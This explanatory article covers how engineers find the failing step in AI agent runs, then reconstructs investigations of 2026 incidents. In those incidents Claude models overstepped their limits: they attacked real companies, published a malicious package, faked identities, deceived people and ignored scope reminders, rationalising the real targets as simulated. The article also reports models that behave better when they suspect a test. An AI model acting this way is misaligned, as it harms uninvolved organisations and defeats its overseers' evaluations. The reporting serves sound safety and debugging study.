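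Real runs create problems that the artificial test avoids. To calculate Shapley values, the program has to keep some actions from the failed run while resampling others. Suppose an agent found a token at step 3 and used it at step 8. If the program resamples step 3 and the agent never finds the token, keeping step 8 would force the agent to use a token it doesn't have. It isn't clear what we could learn about the original failure from the result.

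The number of combinations also doubles with every step. A 20-step run has more than a million, so the program estimates the values from a random selection of orders. An engineer could reduce the computation by comparing only a few important decisions instead of every step.

### Finding the step by reading the record

Rerunning an agent takes time and a safe copy of its environment, so many researchers have instead asked a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the step that caused the failure. They often test this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Its labels mark the earliest mistake in each run that, if corrected, would have led to success. According to Shah, the best accuracy reported when the benchmark appeared in 2025 was about 14%.

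That was hardly better than guessing without reading the record. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculate in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the first step would be right 15.9% of the time on the benchmark's shorter, automatically generated runs. On the longer, hand-crafted runs, always naming the last step would be right about 12% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best original method.

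#### AgenTracer and AgentRx

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive step in a failed run. To create training examples, they had another AI correct one step of a failed run at a time, starting from the beginning, and let the agents continue after each correction. The first correction that led to success marked the decisive step. They also inserted mistakes into successful runs. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled failures, and the trained model beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

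The labels may be less reliable than they seem, because the published algorithm marks a step as decisive after one successful rerun, and an agent can succeed on a rerun by luck. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time without any useful correction, then after trying five irrelevant steps, there is a 67% chance that the algorithm has already marked one of them as decisive. Shah found the same problem with early steps. Repeating each continuation would reduce it.

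Microsoft's AgentRx checks a run for broken rules, then uses a language model to pick the critical step. It converts the run's record to a standard format and generates checks from the tool descriptions, any written policies and the run itself. It applies these checks at each step and gives the model a list of violations with evidence. In one example, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and AgentRx recounts the options in the tool's response to check the number.

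Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced the first release of AgentRx, with 115 hand-labeled failed runs. It reported that AgentRx located the critical step 23.6 percentage points more accurately than prompting alone. The current paper, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), expands the collection to 170 runs and reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier methods. Labeling took people 62.5 hours in total, or around 20 minutes a run, so companies with many failures would want to automate it.

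#### The best results of 2026

Accuracy on Who&When has risen a lot since 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest result on all 184 runs. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces how each suspicious step affected the result.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table with the right film rankings at step 12. Another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the total at step 19 was wrong. The method correctly identified step 16 as the decisive step.

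*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on the shorter runs just by prompting newer models.

| Method and model | Runs tested | Exact step correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, GLM-5.2 | All 184 in Who&When | 17.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| AgentRx, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 38.6% | Deng and colleagues |
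| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | All 184 | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | Shorter / longer runs | 52.4% / 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Prompting, Claude Opus 5 | Shorter / longer runs | 50.8% / 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |

The two papers' results aren't directly comparable. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so a single run changes the score on the longer set by 3.6 percentage points. Still, a better model may help about as much as a better method.

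Deng and colleagues also reached 80.3% on 300 text-based runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*. Its creators replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted one error, so they knew where the failure started. These runs may be easier to diagnose than natural failures, which often contain several mistakes. Barke and colleagues found at least two mistakes in 68% of the runs they studied from Magentic-One, a team of agents that works with websites and files.

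#### What the labels measure

A high score on most of these benchmarks means that a method agrees with the people who labeled the runs, and those people don't all define the decisive step the same way. Barke and colleagues look for the first mistake from which the agents never recovered. In one run, Who&When labels an early mistake as decisive, but the agents recovered from it by switching tools and failed only after a later one. Chen and colleagues add that if one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking it, the checker's step is the decisive one. A company could reasonably want to fix both steps.

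Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the database changes in 596 failed customer-service runs, looking for a change that made the correct final state impossible to reach. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the job. The share of failed runs with such a change ranged from zero to 87.4% across agents and benchmarks.

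When an agent gives up, Naagarajan and Streif label the step where it quit, usually near the end. On three sets of these runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. A destructive failure is more likely to have a real decisive step, because a deletion can make the goal unreachable at an identifiable moment. But that moment may come well after the mistake an engineer needs to fix.

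#### Testing the suspected step

A model's guess about the decisive step is most useful as something to test. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that tests such guesses by changing the suspected step and running the agents again. The paper reports that adding the necessary save points to existing agent systems took considerable work.

When Chen and colleagues let their diagnostic agent rerun parts of a failed run, its accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, those reruns followed the agents for three steps after each change, which may be too few to see whether the task would have succeeded. The labels used to score accuracy were also human judgments, so a correct finding from a rerun would have counted as an error if it contradicted the label.

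Reading the record first could still save many reruns. Resampling every step of a 50-step run 100 times would take 5,000 continuations, while resampling only the suspected step and the three on either side would take 700. On Who&When, the method by Deng and colleagues came within three steps of the labeled step 71.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a single prompt to the same model. Both figures would probably be lower for a 50-step run, because about two-thirds of the benchmark's runs average only nine steps. But if an engineer resamples the nearby steps anyway, the single prompt may be almost as useful as the more elaborate method.

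## A worked investigation: Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) is the most detailed public use of resampling on real incidents. It covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' computer systems during tests. The investigators resampled recorded runs from chosen steps, often after editing what the model had read. Based on the results, Anthropic withdrew part of the explanation it had given six weeks earlier.

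### The four incidents

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". An outside partner, Irregular, built all the exercises. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

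| Model | Runs | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's system and read one person's details | The run used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
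| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |

The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and some contained around 2,000 actions.

The Opus 4.6 incident looks most like an ordinary software fault. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of a mistake in the harness, and the model tried to quit seven more times. Engineers could fix that command in ordinary code, as Railway did with its deletion interface. Anthropic found this incident late and has studied it much less than the other three, so the replays described below do not include it.

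The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is a poor estimate of the failure rate, because it doesn't show how many of those runs had an open connection and a reason to use it. A separate incident gives a better idea, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on while testing Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. That is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 35%.

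### The July explanation and why it changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure would mean the model itself had behaved in ways its developers didn't intend. According to the July account, the models had false information about their situation and mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

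Anthropic also saw a hopeful pattern. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, kept attacking after it recognized that its target was a real company, while the internal research model, the newest, stopped. The company warned that three incidents weren't a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models said. It now described two alignment problems. One was *biased reasoning*, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

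The July account had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. That reasoning was better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession because the models wrote it before they acted. But reasoning written before an action can still fail to reflect what led to the action.

To check the reasoning, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated results as real only three times, about 1% of the total. It described them as simulated 72% of the time and didn't address whether they were real in the other 27%. For the internal research model, the equivalent figures were 66% and 31% while it was debating whether the internet was real.

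These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. The fresh copies had not read the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A careful reader of that prompt would reasonably have been slower to conclude that the internet was real. The investigators also asked the copies a direct question, but for the original model they counted only what it wrote unprompted. A fairer test would give the copies the prompt and the results, but not the original model's earlier reasoning. The edited replays are stronger evidence, because the groups differ only in what the investigators changed.

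The open connection still matters under the new explanation, since Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the problem lay in the supply chain for AI tests, not in four independent model failures. The open connection is a root cause, but closing it doesn't show how a model will behave when it next reaches a real system by another path.

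### Mythos 5: more doubt, but the same actions

Anthropic restored the Mythos 5 run at two early points, one when the model was only looking around and one when it was about to commit to uploading the malicious package. The investigators edited the record to contain signs that the internet was either real or fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

At the second point, signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no significant difference between the groups. If a mistaken belief had driven the attacks, weakening it should have reduced them, so this result counts against the July explanation.

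This doesn't rule out the explanation, though. When the investigators added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package instead. So the model did respond to whether the target was real or simulated, but only when the text made this explicit.

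#### A reminder that wears off

Another test added a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped in these replays without the message, but it stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read.

| Model turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
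| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's continued activity overrides the instruction. The pattern also appeared in the other two incidents the company studied in depth.

To put the message three turns back, the investigators had to leave the model's next three turns unchanged, so the edited record shows a model that reads a clear limit and ignores it three times. Such a record would seldom arise in practice, because 90% of runs would have stopped when the message arrived. The 40% figure is therefore better evidence of how a model behaves after breaking a rule than of how often a reminder would work in practice. A model that has already broken a rule seems much more likely to break it again.

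The investigators saw a similar change when they paused the original run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

Then the harness replaced the long record with a summary, as it did whenever the record grew too large, and the figure rose to about 40%. The figure had fallen after an earlier summary. Ordinary harness software can evidently change how a model describes its situation, even when nothing outside has changed. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

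### Opus 4.7: real, but supposedly permitted

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It seemed to treat its target as a real company that had agreed to take part in the exercise. It answered yes 89% of the time when the investigators asked whether the target was a real company, and 75% of the time when they asked whether it had authorization.

This suggests that evidence of a real target wouldn't change its behavior but evidence about permission would. Anthropic tested both:

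| What the investigators added | Only read public pages or user data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass access controls | Any action against the real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

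The percentages are consistent with 48 replays in each group. If so, the drop from 33 replays to 11 with the notice is far too large to be chance. The results of 69% and 67% don't rule out a real fall, because groups of this size could easily miss one of up to about 20 percentage points. Zero in 48 is also compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

Even so, this is the investigation's clearest example of isolating a cause. It suggests an easy fix, stating in the prompt what the model may and may not touch. The Mythos 5 results suggest checking that such a prohibition still works late in a long run, as well as right after the model reads it.

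### The internal research model: a rare good ending

The internal research model's decision to stop was the main reason for optimism in July. In September, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, letting the model take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

An investigator who looked only at the original run would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A rare success can be as hard to reproduce as a rare failure, though people usually worry about the failure. A company might see an agent stop at the right moment in one run and conclude that it doesn't need a safeguard there.

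Whether the model stopped still depended on evidence that the situation was real. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictional one, or made other details look fake, the model never stopped. They also wrote the opening words of its reasoning for it. The model always stopped when they wrote that the situation was real and never when they wrote that it was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of replays, so those two results should be compared with 14% rather than 5.5%.

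#### Are successive chances to stop independent?

The 5.5% figure covers only ten actions from one point, so it doesn't give the chance that the model would eventually stop. Someone who rolls a die until it shows a six will almost certainly get one, even though each roll has only a one in six chance. Similarly, the step where a run stops can look unlikely even if the run was likely to stop at some point.

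Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's successive decisions are independent. If they are, a low chance of stopping at each step could still make an eventual stop likely, but if they are strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. The table shows how much this matters, with every ten actions treated as one chance to stop.

| Further actions | Runs that have stopped if every stretch has an independent 5.5% chance | Runs that have stopped if 5.5% stop at once and the rest never do |
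|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94% | 5.5% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but other results from the investigation make full independence hard to believe. The reminder test suggests that each further action makes the next one more likely. The chance of stopping also disappeared without signs of a real company, so it would stay at 5.5% only if the model kept finding new evidence as strong as the company's name.

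Longer replays could help settle the question. Investigators could let several hundred continuations run for 500 actions and measure, for each stretch of ten actions, what share of the runs still attacking stopped. A steady share would suggest independent chances of stopping, while a share that fell toward zero would suggest that some runs had become locked into attacking. But a Claude model has to invent the tool results in these replays, because investigators can't run the attacks against the real company again. The longer a replay goes on, the more it depends on those invented results.

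#### Giving the model a way out

Unlike the stop, the model's earlier mistake was typical. When the investigators replayed its debate about whether the internet was real, it wrongly concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it never attacked the targets shown to be real, but it always looked for others that might be simulated.

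Changing the instructions worked much better. The investigators told the model that if the environment was broken, it could end the task with a command without losing marks. The model quit within four turns every time when replays started from the point where it found its original target gone. When they started from its later debate about the internet, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them. The exit was therefore most useful before the model had put effort into an alternative. The Opus 4.6 incident, in which the model kept trying to quit and couldn't, also supports this fix.

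### Trying other models at the same steps

Anthropic also restored the runs at their key decisions and let different models take over, including the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The table's first three rows give the share of replays in which the model did not proceed with the attack on its next turn, and the last row gives the share in which it stopped within ten actions.

| Restored run | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
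|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, committing to its plan | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model, starting its attack | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7, finding the real company | 17% | about 48% | 82% |
| Internal research model, at its original stop | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Opus 5 was perfect in one situation and about as bad as possible in another. A team that replayed only the Mythos 5 incident could have concluded that the problem was fixed in Opus 5.

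The comparison also favors the newer models. Investigators chose these situations because the original models had behaved badly in them, and nobody has searched as hard for the situations where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 behaves worst. The newer models also had to continue from another model's actions, which may be easier to abandon than their own. Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not reliably show how likely the newer models are to start such an attack themselves.

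The exact rates depend on what counts as proceeding. At the step where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it proceeded in about 77% of single-turn replays. In the five-turn test described earlier, it acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Language models graded both tests. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between groups, because they depend less on exactly what a grader counts as proceeding.

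### Re-enacting the incidents from the beginning

Every replay includes the model's earlier misbehavior, so a model may continue an attack partly because its record shows that it has already spent hours on one. To avoid this, Anthropic built new exercises and ran models through them from the start. Another AI, the auditor, created each simulated environment and supplied the results of the model's commands. The model could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope.

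Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving someone, planting a malicious file and breaking into a third party's system. Opus 5 took at least one such action in 31% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did in 33%.

Anthropic presents this as an improvement, which it is compared with Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, and Sonnet 5 scored 12%. The results therefore look more like one unusually bad model followed by a return to roughly the earlier level than like steady progress.

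The re-enactments also weaken Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly set out the scope. The re-enactments stated a scope, but Mythos 5 still went outside it in most runs.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models would cause harm in real use. The auditor tries to bring out bad behavior, which Anthropic says probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Anthropic also doesn't know how often customers give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits.

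A harder problem is that the re-enactments are simulations. In every harmful run, the model wrote that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that acts on such a belief in a re-enactment may be reasoning well, but in the original incidents the same belief was wrong and real organizations were harmed. The re-enactments can't fully distinguish a model that recognizes simulations from one that assumes it is in a simulation whenever that's convenient.

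#### AISI's results

AISI investigated its own incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rewrote the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25.

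When asked directly, the model often said that continuing would harm a real person. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The two newer models look far safer in these simulations than in Anthropic's re-enactments, partly because AISI counted only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic counted earlier acts such as faking an identity. Both investigations found Mythos 5 the worst of the Claude models they tested. The investigations aren't fully independent, because both used versions of Petri, an auditing program Anthropic developed.

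AISI also found a reason to doubt the apparent improvement. Mythos 5 considered whether it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. A model that suspects such a test may behave better because of it. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't say how much of the fall in attacks came from better alignment and how much from models recognizing the test. This bias works in the opposite direction from the earlier one, since thinking that the targets are fake can make a model more willing to attack.

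### The search through training

Replays can show which information changes a model's behavior, but not why the model responds that way. To find out why, Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no single root cause.

The investigators first wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tended to bring out biased reasoning and ran each model through them five times. A grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. The median score was 5 to 7 for most older models, 4 for Mythos 5, and 1 for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

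Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the re-enactments, so biased reasoning alone can't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more harmful. Ability may be part of the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 held back in AISI's scenarios, the models mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope. A more capable model with the same attitude would overcome more of those obstacles.

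Next, the investigators looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. They found mild forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. In Mythos 5, this reasoning appeared in 3.4% of attempts early in the stage and 2.0% late in it. It didn't increase in any of the other four models they checked. Biased reasoning should have become more common if the scoring had rewarded it, so Anthropic thinks its training tasks probably didn't encourage it directly.

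One pattern more closely resembled the incident. In about 0.025% of attempts, Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly on a mock website and justified it by saying that the site was simulated. The site was indeed simulated in training, and some of the tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. A model could plausibly learn from many such tasks to assume that an uncertain environment is fake. But this evidence doesn't closely match the harm either. Late in training, the rate on the relevant group of tasks was 0.21% for Opus 5 and 0.14% for Mythos 5.

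A model might also pick up a harmful tendency indirectly. Anthropic tested a simplified version of another 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. Training can therefore produce this behavior without rewarding the attack itself, though the test doesn't show that this happened with Mythos 5.

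#### The missing alignment exercises

The best evidence about training comes from exercises designed to teach a model when to stop. In one, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of these exercises and one without. The version without them also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

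The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. Its alignment tests were too noisy to rule out a modest decline, and they didn't include the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 later did the most damage.

Afterwards, researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a broader set of alignment exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5.

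This is close to a proper experiment, since both models came from the same starting point. It supports the idea that more exercises would have reduced biased reasoning. But it compares only two finished models, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs. The score also measures how a model reasons in 12 simulated scenarios, not how often it causes harm. A stronger test would be to put the retrained model through the 150-run exercise in which Mythos 5 scored 82%.

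### METR's independent investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets access to the transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

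As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on either set of incidents. It has published two other assessments of Anthropic that readers could mistake for them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

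METR had much greater access for the second assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similar redactions in the incident investigation would make it hard for outsiders to check the replays. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, but the transcripts of the other six runs are not public.

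## Intermittent faults in conventional software and inside agent systems

Decades before AI agents existed, engineers struggled with failures they couldn't reproduce. Many of these failures looked random but came from intermittent faults, which are ordinary defects that cause failure only under conditions that are hard to see or recreate. Agent systems contain such faults too, because the model runs inside a lot of conventional software. An engineer who blames a failure on the model's randomness may overlook a fault in that software.

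### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Jim Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which built systems that kept running when a part failed. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) divides software faults into two kinds. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time the program repeats the operation. A *Heisenbug*, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, usually doesn't cause another failure when the program retries it.

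Gray argued that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing has removed the ones that cause a failure every time. The remaining faults cause failures only under rare conditions, such as a brief hardware problem, a full disk or two tasks running in the wrong order, and those conditions have usually changed by the time the program tries again.

Tandem's systems took advantage of this. When a process detected an error, it stopped, and a second copy took over and retried the operation. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems for one program, the spooler, which queues documents for printing. The second copy also failed in only one of 132 cases. However, this is one mature program, and the logs include only detected errors, not wrong results that set off no check.

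Retrying works only if the second attempt differs from the first. Gray pointed out that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep will hit the same software bug together. A fully deterministic agent, retried from the same state, will likewise repeat its failure. The system also has to undo whatever the first attempt did. Tandem used transactions for this, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all get canceled. An agent that deletes a volume through an interface with no undo can't reverse the deletion before retrying.

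Successful retries also leave the fault in place, and may hide it for years.

"Heisenbug" has a second, probably original, meaning. Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs* quotes Bruce Lindsay, a database researcher who was there when the term was coined. Lindsay defined a Heisenbug as a problem that goes away when someone tries to look at it. For example, turning on extra logging can change a program's timing enough to prevent the failure.

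Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi introduced a broader category, the *Mandelbug*, in *Fighting Bugs* (2007). Named after the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, a Mandelbug has a complicated path from fault to failure. The failure may appear long after the trigger, or it may depend on indirect factors such as the timing of inputs or what other programs are doing. Grottke and Trivedi treat Lindsay's Heisenbugs as one type of Mandelbug and classify every fault that isn't a Mandelbug as a Bohrbug. In a later study with Allen Nikora, they classified 520 software faults from 18 NASA missions and found that about 61% were Bohrbugs and 37% were Mandelbugs.

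These definitions can put the same fault in different categories. Lecture notes by Uppal (2011), in *CMPSCI 691ST Systems*, define a Bohrbug as a bug that occurs consistently under a well-defined set of conditions, even if nobody knows what they are. By that definition, a fault that seems random may turn out to be a Bohrbug. Grottke and Trivedi's label depends on how complicated the conditions are, so it doesn't change when an engineer works them out.

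### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons. The operator moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displaying "Malfunction 54" and a dose much lower than planned. The operator resumed the treatment, as operators routinely did after the machine's frequent stops. The patient had actually received an enormous overdose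 and died five months later.

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and couldn't reproduce the message. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, so the center started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine gave another fatal overdose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly which keys to press. They eventually found that the speed of the editing mattered. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to cause the malfunction at will. An AECL engineer phoned the next day to say that the company still couldn't reproduce it. AECL succeeded after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

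#### Why typing speed mattered

The fault was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on the order or timing of concurrent activities. One part of the software stored the treatment mode the operator typed. A second part used the stored mode to set up the beam, including magnets that took about eight seconds to adjust. A third used it to rotate a turntable that put the right equipment in the beam's path.

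The code that set the beam was supposed to detect whether the operator changed the mode while the magnets were moving, but a bug turned off this check after the first of several short delays. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

X-ray treatment used a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, because the metal parts that produced and spread the X-rays absorbed much of the energy. Those parts were out of the way in the electron position. With the X-ray beam current in that position, AECL measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

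The Tyler center had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. Even if one treatment in 500 had gone wrong, an engineer would have needed about 1,500 random repeats for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, assuming the repeats included fast edits as often as real treatments did. An engineer who always typed slowly could have repeated the treatment indefinitely without a failure. Once Hager knew the trigger, he could reproduce the failure almost every time.

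#### What reproduction revealed and what it missed

Reproducing the malfunction let Hager and AECL measure the dose and led AECL to the faulty code. AECL made an ordinary repair, moving the instruction that turned off the check and adding a variable to record whether the operator was still editing.

Reproducing the malfunction didn't reveal the exact doses the patients had received. When different clinics reproduced it, the doses varied enormously because the software started the beam with different pulse rates on different machines.

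It also missed a second fault, which caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Investigators couldn't reproduce that accident. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then found the fault by examining the software. During setup, the program checked the turntable's position only if a counter wasn't zero. The program added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. With randomly timed presses, an engineer would need about 765 tries for a 95% chance of hitting the fault. AECL fixed it by storing a constant instead of counting.

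More fundamentally, the Therac-25 relied on software for protection that older machines had built into their hardware. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, Frank Borger noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week when new students started using it, then ran normally for months. The students made unusual editing mistakes that triggered the fault, but separate circuits stopped the beam, so nobody was hurt. According to an AECL manager, the hardware and software changes planned after the Tyler accidents would also have prevented the Yakima overdose, but AECL hadn't installed them yet.

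An earlier accident shows the danger of fixing an unconfirmed cause. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL couldn't reproduce the failure and suspected a faulty switch. It changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and claimed the change made it at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima developed strange burns that December, the hospital ruled out an overdose partly because of this claim. Leveson and Turner think a software fault probably caused the Hamilton accident.

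Timing faults still cause major failures in conventional software. Willison (2025) quotes Amazon's explanation of a 14.5-hour disruption to one of its database services in October 2025. Two copies of a program were updating the service's internet addresses. One was running unusually late and replaced a new plan for those addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan during its normal cleanup, which removed every address for the service in the affected region.

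### Flaky tests

A much more common version of this problem in software is the *flaky test*, an automated test that can both pass and fail on the same code. In 2016, John Micco of Google reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail.

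In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied the causes by examining how programmers had fixed flaky tests in the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects. The most common cause, in nearly half of the cases they could classify, was a test that didn't wait properly for something, such as a reply from a server. Other concurrency problems accounted for about 20%, and tests that depended on the order in which they ran for about 12%.

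Huo and colleagues compare an agent's varying test results to flaky tests. Developers usually rerun a flaky test and ignore the failure if the test then passes. This saves time when the fault is in the test, but about a quarter of the flaky-test fixes that Luo and colleagues studied changed the program being tested, and nearly all of those corrected a real bug. A team that reruns an agent's failed tests until they pass is probably ignoring some real bugs too.

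### Comparing passing and failing runs

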